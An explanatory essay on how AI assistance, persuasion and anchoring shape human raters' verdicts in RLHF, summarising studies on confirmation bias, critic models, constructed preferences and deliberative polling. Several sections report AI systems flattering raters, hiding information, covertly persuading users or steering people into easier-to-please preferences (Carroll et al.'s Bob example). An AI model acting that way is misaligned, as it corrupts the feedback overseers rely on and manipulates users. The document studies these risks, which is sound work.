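Reading evidence doesn't always lead raters to reject a mistaken answer they have already seen. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies with questions in medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI system was usually, but not always, right. It answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

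In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with the system. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing, and after the conversation they were right 71% of the time. The system itself was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always copying it. The probability they gave to the system's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81, but it rose less when the system was wrong, so they weren't following it blindly.

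Half the participants also read arguments the system had written for both answers. They moved less toward the system's answer than the other half did and were more accurate on questions the system got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. This fits the Google DeepMind study, where opposing arguments also reduced over-reliance without improving overall accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the system had initially got it wrong. In 40 of them, the person caught the system contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the system happened to argue for the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions would fail against a system that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

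The second study gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, estimated again, did about 20 minutes of online research and then gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer.

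The list didn't help. The group that received it was right 73% of the time, and the other group 74%. Both groups became more confident in the system's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same Lojban words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in the word for crying. One item on GPT-4's list was to check whether the opening words were correct. Someone who checked would have confirmed part of GPT-4's explanation without learning anything about which option was right. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the system's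 claims. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions on GPT-4's lists were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

A third group of only ten people did the research without any AI help and was right 73% of the time. Their average was almost the same as the other groups', but their individual scores varied much more. Two people were right on 89.6% and 87.5% of the questions, better than any of the 106 assisted participants, and two others were right on 58.3% and 50.0%. These results would fit the idea that assistance holds back good researchers and helps weak ones, but ten people are too few to show whether it does. The groups may also have reached similar averages in different ways. The assisted participants scored close to the system itself, which suggests that they copied many of its errors.

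### Why an earlier study looked better

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an experiment with more optimistic results, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022. People who talked with an unreliable AI system did better on questions from a broad test of factual knowledge and a test of reading comprehension than the system alone or people working alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the system.

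The new analysis found that people who got the factual questions right sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who got them wrong). In a repeat of the experiment, the gap was larger (3.6 against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the system's. This would beat the person or the system alone, without anybody detecting an error in the system's reasoning. It would work less well with newer systems, because a person is less likely to know something that the system doesn't.

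The number of messages doesn't prove this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. On the reading questions, the researchers found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. But a team may score higher simply because the person and the assistant know different things, so a higher score isn't enough to establish that people are good at judging the assistant.

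### When nobody has an answer key

Many rating tasks have no right answer to check against. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied one such task with 410 annotators. The main experiment used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators chose from 20 labels for themes such as mistrust, family influence or basing decisions on data. Five people read each quotation, and the researchers kept a label if at least three chose it.

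Some annotators worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as labels already highlighted. When people worked alone, 40% of GPT-4's labels matched their choices. When people saw the suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the labels were already highlighted.

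With the suggestions, the annotators felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they weren't any faster. They did no better or worse on questions testing that understanding, so they apparently hadn't stopped reading.

The researchers then used the people's labels as a gold standard and scored GPT-4 against them, as developers often do. They used a measure called F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that people also chose with the share of people's labels that the model also chose. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a single label it works out as

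$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times (\text{quotations that both labelled})}{(\text{quotations the model labelled}) + (\text{quotations people labelled})}$$

Suppose GPT-4 gives the label "basing decisions on data" to 16 quotations, and people working alone give it to 4 of those 16 and no others. The score is $2 \times 4 / (16 + 4) = 0.4$. If other annotators see GPT-4's suggestions and give the label to 19 quotations, including 14 of GPT-4's 16, the score is $2 \times 14 / (16 + 19) = 0.8$. The 4 and the 19 are the real counts for this label, and the other numbers are invented.

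Across all the labels, GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the people who worked alone and 0.79 against the people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from changes in the people's labels. Such changes could also affect the conclusions drawn from the conversations. Among the annotators who worked alone, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal reasons for people's vaccine decisions. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, it tied for second most common.

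### Improvement or anchoring?

GPT-4 may have found themes that people overlooked, so these results don't prove anchoring. There is evidence that this can happen. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts with characteristics of the speaker, compared labels from a batch of over 10,000 items with a later, more careful version, looking only at texts whose labels had been in dispute. The original annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but for many characteristics they had missed about half the cases. A language model caught some of the missed cases, including a remark in Italian that something didn't look vegetarian.

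Schroeder and colleagues' results would look much the same whether GPT-4 reminded people of themes they had missed or people simply accepted its plausible suggestions. In both cases, people would move toward its labels, agree with one another more often and feel more confident. Researchers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of reliability, but people who accept the same suggestion haven't given independent opinions. Showing Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists the same suggested score could make them agree about boundaries, but their agreement wouldn't show that the score was right.

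Schroeder and colleagues gave another group suggestions from a second model, Meta's Llama. Llama scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. These averages alone can't settle the question, since both assisted groups might have moved toward the same better labels. Comparing the two groups' labels would help. If the suggestions only helped people notice what was in the quotations, the groups should mostly agree even where the models disagreed, but if each group followed its own model, they should disagree wherever the models did.

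Developers could run a similar test on purpose by giving different raters opposite suggestions about the same pair of answers. In the tone example, half the raters could read a case for the warm answer and half a case for the curt one. If each half preferred the answer it had read a case for, that would show that the assistant can push raters in either direction, and the developer would have no reason to treat one half's verdict, rather than the other's, as the true preference.

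Replacing the raters with AI judges wouldn't avoid the problem. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that AI judges also anchor on earlier labels and scores. In one test with human-labelled data, seeing an earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections the judges would otherwise have made. It also changed about 10% of their correct judgments to the wrong answer the researchers had supplied.

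### An assistant related to the model it judges

An assistant can mislead raters without expressing any opinion if it misses the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. Developers often create this problem by building the critic and the answerer from the same model. OpenAI started both CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries and to criticise them.

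The researchers saw it as an advantage that the critic should know about any mistake the writer knows about. That would help when a model has the relevant knowledge but carelessly fails to use it, though not when it never learned the relevant fact. The researchers also found signs that their models could recognise a poor answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, so even what the critic knows may not reach the rater.

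Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers about drug interactions. In 60 cases it had learned the relevant fact but made a slip, and in the other 40 its training data never covered the interaction. A critic built from the same model might catch 54 of the slips and none of the other errors. A less capable critic with different training might catch only 70% of each kind, but that would be 70 errors in total, compared with 54.

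RLHF can make the gap worse over time. If raters depend on the related critic, training will discourage the errors it catches, and the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that neither model can recognise. Raters may then take the lack of warnings about these answers as reassurance. The shared errors will also distort estimates of how often raters are wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which AI judges that share biases or training data with the model they evaluate may reward text that merely "sounds like what an LLM would write".

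Choosing a critic from another company reduces the problem but may not remove it. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's and only 0.44 against those of the unassisted people. GPT-4's labels also matched Llama's more closely than they matched people's. The models may have been better at the task, or they may have shared an interpretation of the labels that people didn't.

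The Google DeepMind assistant and the model it checked were also both versions of Gemini. But the researchers' software ensured that the assistant's quotations matched the web pages exactly, so raters could read text that no version of Gemini had written. This is another reason to prefer quotations to verdicts, though the protection is incomplete because the assistant still chose what to search for and which passages to quote.

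### Help that leaves the judgment with the rater

A developer can ask for a rater's own verdict before showing any help. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's labels only after giving their own. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which making a decision first reduced over-reliance. But the participants in Recchia and colleagues' second study gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and they still moved toward it when it was wrong. They knew so little about the topics that their first estimates were hardly more than guesses. Asking first is still useful because the developer can keep both verdicts, see which way each rater moved, and check a sample of the reversals for new errors.

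People can also decide what matters before any AI system helps judge the answers. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends that human experts list the information a good answer needs, and that the AI system only check whether each answer contains it. For the supplement question, a pharmacist could specify that the answer must say not to combine the two products. The system would then look for that warning, and anyone could check its work by reading the answer. This prevents the experts from anchoring on the system's output when they decide what a good answer needs. However, they have to anticipate what will matter, and they may not think of a new mistake that a new model makes.

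Raters are least protected from the assistant's influence when they only review its proposed verdict. The same paper warns that people under time pressure tend to believe the AI system and approve its proposals. This is also the cheapest arrangement for a developer who already has an assistant, and it produces verdicts that look human and agree with one another.

Showing raters evidence without a verdict works best when the evidence can settle the question. In the supplement example, a developer could show raters the passage from the drug reference and leave the choice to them. In the tone example, raters could read research on dependence without seeing the assistant's opinion of the two answers. But someone still has to choose which research to show, and raters who read only about dependence may switch to the curt answer as readily as if the assistant had recommended it. Recording their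 verdicts before they read the research would show whether they switched, but not why.

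## Does new information reveal a preference or create one?

To find out why a rater switched, a developer has to separate what the rater believes from what the rater cares about. Decision theorists do this by writing the worth of an option as a sum over its possible outcomes:

$$U(A) = \sum_o P(o \mid A)\,v(o)$$

Suppose $P(o \mid A)$ is how likely a rater thinks outcome $o$ is if a user receives answer A, and $v(o)$ is how much the rater values that outcome. The rater picks the answer with the higher expected value. True information that changes only the probabilities can expose the rater's mistake about the world. Anything that changes the values replaces the preference, because the rater now wants something else.

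In the supplement example, suppose a rater values the benefit of the supplement at 1, a harmful interaction at −100 and going without the supplement at 0. A naive rater who thinks one user in 1,000 would come to harm values the reassuring answer at $0.999 - 0.1$, or about 0.9, and so prefers it to the blunt warning, which is worth 0. At the risk given in the reference entry, 5 in 100, the reassuring answer is worth $0.95 - 5 = -4.05$, and the rater prefers the warning. The rater's values are the same in both cases, and by those values the first choice was wrong.

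In the tone example, suppose a rater values the warmth of an answer at 2 and a user's becoming dependent on chatbots at −30, and thinks the warm answer has a 1% chance of causing dependence. The warm answer is then worth $2 - 0.3 = 1.7$ and the curt one 0. After the assistant's remark, the rater switches to the curt one. The warm answer would now be worth $2 - 3 = -1$ if the rater's estimate of the chance had risen to 10%, or if it were still 1% but the rater had come to value dependence at −300. Asking how strongly the rater prefers the curt answer would not show which had changed, because the strength is the same in both cases.

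Asking the rater to estimate the probability of dependence would show whether a new belief can explain the switch. With the original values, the warm answer stops being worthwhile when the chance of dependence passes 2 in 30, or about 7%. If the rater's estimate rose only from 1% to 3%, the new belief can't explain the switch. If it rose to 10%, the new belief can explain it, and researchers can then investigate whether 10% is close to the true figure. If the true figure turned out to be 1%, the rater's original values would favour the warm answer.

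So a standard that combines the rater's original values with the most accurate probabilities available is better than the informed verdict for scoring a naive verdict. It matches the informed verdict about the supplement but may differ from it about tone.

But the division between beliefs and values depends on how a developer describes the outcomes. Suppose the rater learns that people who depend on chatbots see less of their friends. If the developer's list of outcomes includes "dependence", the rater values that outcome less than before, which looks like a new preference. If the list includes "losing touch with friends", the rater values that outcome the same as before but thinks it more likely, which looks like a corrected belief. Regan's Jones, who no longer wants to visit Chicago but still wants to see his friend, could also be described either way. The developer has to describe outcomes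 in terms of what raters care about for its own sake, and raters may not be able to say what that is.

### Preferences that people build when asked

The formula also assumes that a rater's values exist before anyone asks about them. Psychologists have doubted this since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a study of gambles. In experiments of this kind, one gamble offers a very good chance of a small prize, and the other a smaller chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer gamble but name a higher price for the riskier one, so their two answers imply opposite preferences. They learn nothing new between the two questions, so neither answer is better informed.

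Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options and construct a preference when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues think many raters do this. Wording can change which option people choose, as when they read that 90% of patients survive a treatment rather than that 10% die. In gambling studies, people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. RLHF could have the same problem, because some developers ask raters to choose between answers and others ask for a score.

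The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from those that come to mind. To see what this would mean for an assisted verdict, suppose a rater in the tone example has ten equally weighty considerations, six for the warm answer and four for the curt one, and judges by whichever three come to mind. If all trios are equally likely, the warm answer wins in 80 of 120, or 67%.

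Now the assistant mentions dependence, which was already one of the four considerations for the curt answer. Dependence is then certain to be among the three, and the other two come from the remaining nine. The warm answer wins only if both of those favour it, which happens in 15 of the 36 possible pairs, or 42%. Most raters like this one would now choose the curt answer, although they learned nothing new from the remark and still care about the same things. The remark also moved them away from the verdict that the ten considerations, taken together, support.

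### Ratings that may not contain a preference

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such effects in existing rating data. They sorted responses into four kinds by how much each shows about what the rater wants. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical text scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | What it means | One rater's scores for the same answer | Cases out of 44 |
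|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater builds a judgment from whatever is salient | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the task or the scale | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
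| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a claim about insurrection leaders: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the numbers don't mean that only one rating in 44 is genuine. They also had to judge from the content why a score had changed. The rater who gave the Kanye reply an 87 and later a 54 may have first thought it balanced and then evasive, but no one asked why the score changed.

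In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. One person gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, but 70.8% were within 15 points. The researchers found only seven usable pairs of any kind, and one person decided which were equivalent.

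Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters affect the labels that a developer would train on. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random groups of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so averaging across raters would not cancel out the inconsistency. They also simulated majority votes among five raters, and report that removing the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority called a request harmful in 18.6% of cases.

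The 18.6% figure may be too high. An appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the dataset has 150 requests, 18.6% matches those two counts added together, and removing the inconsistent raters alone would flip about 11%. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Someone who thinks one privacy request is harmless and another appalling will have widely varying scores within that theme, but may be judging each request carefully. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the labels, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

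A developer who counts reversals also needs a comparison group of raters who judge the same pair twice with no new information. Suppose 30 of 100 raters switch after reading a note, but 20 of 100 would switch if asked again without it. The note may have caused as few as 10 of the 30 switches, and the other 20 are not evidence of mistakes. Without the comparison group, the reversal rate is hard to interpret.

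### Defending a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives a reason for caution about asking raters to explain why they switched. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, a new page then showed the chosen answer and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

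Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 cases. In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Such clear defences of the wrong answer were a minority. In 21% of the swaps, the justification drew on the text the person had rejected. In 34.5%, it matched the answer they had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). Some people in the 34.5% had apparently kept their original preference and justified it from memory, either not noticing the swap or not wanting to object.

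An experiment of this size can show that raters often let a false record of their choice stand under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. The paper's margin of error, from 86.2% to 94.2%, assumes the 200 swaps are independent, though each person contributed four. The participants couldn't see both answers while they wrote, and they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs had no obvious winner. AI models also did most of the work of classifying the justifications. Wu counts an unnoticed swap as a corrupted label, but ordinary rating software doesn't swap answers, and the participants' original choices were still on record.

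Wu's experiment weakens the case for trusting raters' explanations. If a rater can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, their reason for switching to the curt answer may not be what caused the switch. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which researchers secretly changed people's choices, with lasting effects. People who believed they had chosen a particular face were more likely to choose it later, and people whose political answers had been reversed changed how they intended to vote. In those cases, the false record seems to have helped create a matching preference.

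### When a weekend of discussion counts as the better opinion

Political scientists have decades of experience treating informed opinion as better than ordinary opinion. In a deliberative poll, researchers first survey a random, representative sample of the public about an issue. They then send the participants balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and question competing experts and politicians. Afterward, the researchers repeat the survey. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged.

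Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, describe the goal of deliberative polling as moving people toward their "full-consideration" attitudes, which they would hold after unlimited reflection with unlimited information. This is close to the fully informed self that Harsanyi and Railton imagined, but participants in the poll have only a weekend.

Critics think the discussion itself may cause much of the change in raters' verdicts. Sunstein (2000) argued that groups tend to polarise, meaning that members end up further in the direction they already leaned. As a consensus forms, members become reluctant to mention facts that might contradict it, which biases the discussion. Raters who discussed the tone example could become increasingly certain that the warm answer was dangerous just because the people who liked it had gone quiet.

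Luskin and colleagues tested 21 deliberative polls for three suspected distortions: polarisation, opinions becoming more alike, and opinions moving toward those of socially advantaged participants. They found no strong or routine pattern of any of the three. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) likewise concluded that the process neither biases nor polarises opinions. James Fishkin developed the method, so he is not a neutral judge, but the moderators, balanced materials and competing experts may well prevent the polarisation Sunstein describes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change in deliberation to participants taking up well-reasoned arguments.

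Even without group pressure, it's unclear whether the participants corrected their beliefs or changed their values. Someone who turns against a tax after the weekend may have learned that it raises little money, or may have come to care more about the people who pay it. *Deliberative polling*, a guide from the British charity Involve, adds that some of the changes tend to reverse over time. If participants reverted because they forgot the facts, their opinion at the end of the weekend better reflects their informed view, but if the mood of the event wore off, their ordinary opinion does. Researchers could learn which is more likely by testing the participants' knowledge again at the follow-up.

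Participants in deliberative polls hear from opposing experts and can question them, while an assisted rater usually reads one critique from one assistant. A developer who wanted to cite these polls in support of assisted verdicts would need to give raters conditions closer to those of the polls.

### Persuasion that fades

Experiments on persuasion show how far a one-sided assistant might move people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations about British policy issues and charitable giving. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On the policy issues, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.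 Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved them about 13 points further and the elite debaters moved them 8.3 points further.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

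The participants were also poor judges of the accuracy of what they had heard. They were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Many people who had absorbed false claims therefore believed they were better informed, and a developer who asked raters whether the assistant had been informative would be misled in the same way.

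Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar when 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system. Depending on its instructions, the system could raise or lower belief in the theory, and it was not consistently better at promoting the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the system as more informative than those who heard the case against it. This was persuasion about facts, so the formula treats it as a change in probabilities, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs. Instructing the system to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. This suggests that developers can make an assistant safer, though accurate claims can still be one-sided.

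*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion on a yes-or-no question about the policy by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

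The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since people don't often bring up economic policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. That is reassuring about elections but much less so about assisted rating, where raters have agreed to read an argument about the question they are about to answer and give a verdict straight afterwards. Assisted rating is much closer to the open conversation than to the eight weeks of covert argument, although a short critique is probably less persuasive than a long discussion.

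The timing of the verdict matters too, because most of the persuasive effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who records the verdict a minute after the critique measures the assistant's effect near its peak, and a reward model trained on that verdict will still reflect it after the rater has moved back toward their earlier view.

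### Which version of the person should count?

An AI system that can change what people want can also make them easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Most methods for training AI systems assume a single fixed reward function, which gives a number to each thing the system does. In this model, the person instead moves through different "cognitive states", each with its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions affect which state $\theta$ comes next.

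One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The original Bob rates each showing at −100, and the converted Bob rates each one at +100. If the developer scores each action by how Bob feels at the time, the first showing scores −100, the second brings the total to zero, and the third makes it positive, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If the developer uses only Bob's final opinion, converting him is the best plan even with a single showing.

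Counting only Bob's initial opinion would protect his original views, but it would do the same if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist. If he later gave up those beliefs, the system would try to restore them. Following initial opinions can also lead a person into a life they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he was.

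They compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each. Six of them differ mainly in whose evaluation counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system may change people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | Early views become fixed, and the person may end up unhappy |
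| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| All versions, which must each prefer the result to the system's doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

One of the other two objectives forbids the system from changing the person's path at all, which can leave it with almost no permitted actions. The other makes the system ignore the future, which doesn't remove every incentive to influence people.

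Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to optimizing for a person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. An AI model can therefore gain by flattering raters or hiding information. An assisted verdict comes later still, after the assistant has also affected the rater. Treating that verdict as the gold standard means treating the latest version of the rater as the correct one, and nothing in their formal model justifies choosing it over earlier versions.

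The mathematics doesn't contain a reason either. Suppose an assistant plays Bob music that he finds unbearable at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but most people would call the conspiracy case corruption and the music case education. We judge them differently because of our views on conspiracy theories and music, which the reward functions don't include.

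It would help if Carroll and colleagues' model separated beliefs from preferences. A cognitive state in the model includes everything that affects a person's evaluation, so it mixes the two. If every version of the rater has to agree, a naive rater who mistakenly believes that the supplement is safe could veto a change to the blunt warning. A developer could avoid this by giving every version of the rater the same accurate probabilities before asking whether they agree. With a 5% risk of harm, the earlier and later versions of the rater in the supplement example would both choose the warning. In the tone example, with a 1% chance of dependence, the version who values dependence at −30 would still choose the warm answer, and the version who values it at −300 would choose the curt one.

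### Preferences that stay put

Many preferences, such as the wish to avoid being poisoned, are much more stable than these experiments might suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and think the problem mostly affects unfamiliar or value-laden judgments. Even in their reactor-style comparisons, most raters gave similar scores to differently worded requests. In Wu's experiment, many justifications matched the original choice even though the screen showed another one. Opinions on policy also moved most of the way back after the persuasive conversations, which suggests that people had existing views to return to.

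Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference, which a developer can test:

- It stays the same when researchers ask again later.
- It doesn't depend on the wording of the question or on which answer comes first.
- It fits the person's views on related matters.
- It predicts what the person does when the choice is real.

The simplest test is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater is unlikely to remember the first answer. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add an estimated $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeating items identifies raters who answer at random, but a developer would also need to vary the wording to detect preferences that depend on it.

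Passing the tests doesn't make a verdict correct. A rater who firmly believes that the supplement is safe will choose the reassuring answer every time, whatever the order or wording. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "friendly" will also be consistent, but will be answering a different question from the one the developer meant. A preference that an assistant has created could be just as stable, like the converted Bob's. The tests work best on the values in the formula, which can't be looked up, while the probabilities need outside evidence.

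A developer could therefore test raters' values before giving them any help. In the supplement example, the developer might ask how bad a harmful interaction would be compared with missing out on the supplement, then ask again in different words a few weeks later. Nearly everyone would probably give the same ranking both times, and the developer could then, with some confidence, treat the reference entry as a correction.

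In the tone example, a rater might choose the warm answer on three occasions, regardless of which answer is shown first, then switch to the curt one after the assistant's remark. If a month later the rater still remembers the remark but has gone back to the warm answer, the assistant's effect was probably temporary, and the earlier verdict is the better guide. If the rater still prefers the curt answer, the developer needs to know whether the rater's estimate of the risk has changed enough to explain the switch, and whether the new estimate is right. If the estimate hasn't changed enough, the assistant most likely gave the rater a new preference.

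## Would the raters themselves call the first verdict a mistake?

So far, the developer has used probabilities and repeated questions to work out why a rater switched. The developer could also show the rater both verdicts, explain how they conflict, and ask which one the rater stands by. On this proposal, a verdict is a mistake if the rater would withdraw it after seeing the conflict. Nobody has to describe a fully informed self, and the developer doesn't choose the rater's values.

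Economists have tried this for decades with choices between gambles. Gambles make a good test because, as in the tone example, nobody can look up which one a person should prefer.

### Savage corrects himself

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on a few rules, which decision theorists call axioms. One of them, the sure-thing principle, concerns two options that give the same result if a certain event happens. That shared result, whatever it is, should not affect the choice between them. At a symposium in Paris in 1952 the economist Maurice Allais put some imaginary choices to Savage, who broke his own rule. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage set out a problem of this kind as a lottery with 100 tickets:

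| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people, including Savage at first, prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because its prize is certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because its bigger prize is almost as likely. But Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, as do Gambles 3 and 4. On the other 11 tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage therefore switched to Gamble 3. He wrote that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in the ordinary way, but that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

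He learned nothing new about the prizes or the odds by drawing the table, but he noticed that two of his preferences didn't fit a rule he accepted.

Other people were less willing to be corrected. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people imaginary choices like these, showed them an argument for the option they had rejected, and let them choose again. Most of those who had broken Savage's rule broke it again. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call this second result puzzling because participants found the argument against Savage's rule more compelling, yet most followed the rule on Allais's problem.

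In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa turned Savage's experience into a general test. On his view, behaviour is irrational for a person if an analysis of it would embarrass them into wanting to change it. Someone who understands the analysis and carries on is rational by their own standards, so the same choice can be a mistake for one person and not for another.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, distinguish two ways of running such a test. In one, which Humphrey and Kruse have used, the experimenter shows people an argument against the choice they made. Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people broke Savage's rule and 87 followed it. After reading the case for the rule, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. But after reading Allais's case for breaking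 the rule, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, which brought the number of rule-breakers to 61.

By Gilboa's test, the 32 were mistaken to break the rule and the 33 were mistaken to keep it. Both may be true, since people can differ. But each group heard only one side, so some people in each might have switched the other way if they had heard the other argument. An AI assistant that criticises whichever answer a rater chose would create the same problem.

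### Choosing the rules first

The other way is to let people choose their own rules before anyone criticises them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Any decision in the experiment could be the one that set a participant's payment.

The researchers first showed participants rules drawn as patterns of coloured circles, where each circle stood for an unknown lottery with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make the relevant choice for them or to choose themselves. Six rules were standard axioms. Six were control rules that reversed them, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". The other six were meaningless and helped to hide the pattern. About 85% of participants wanted a typical standard rule, and about 10% wanted a typical control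 rule.

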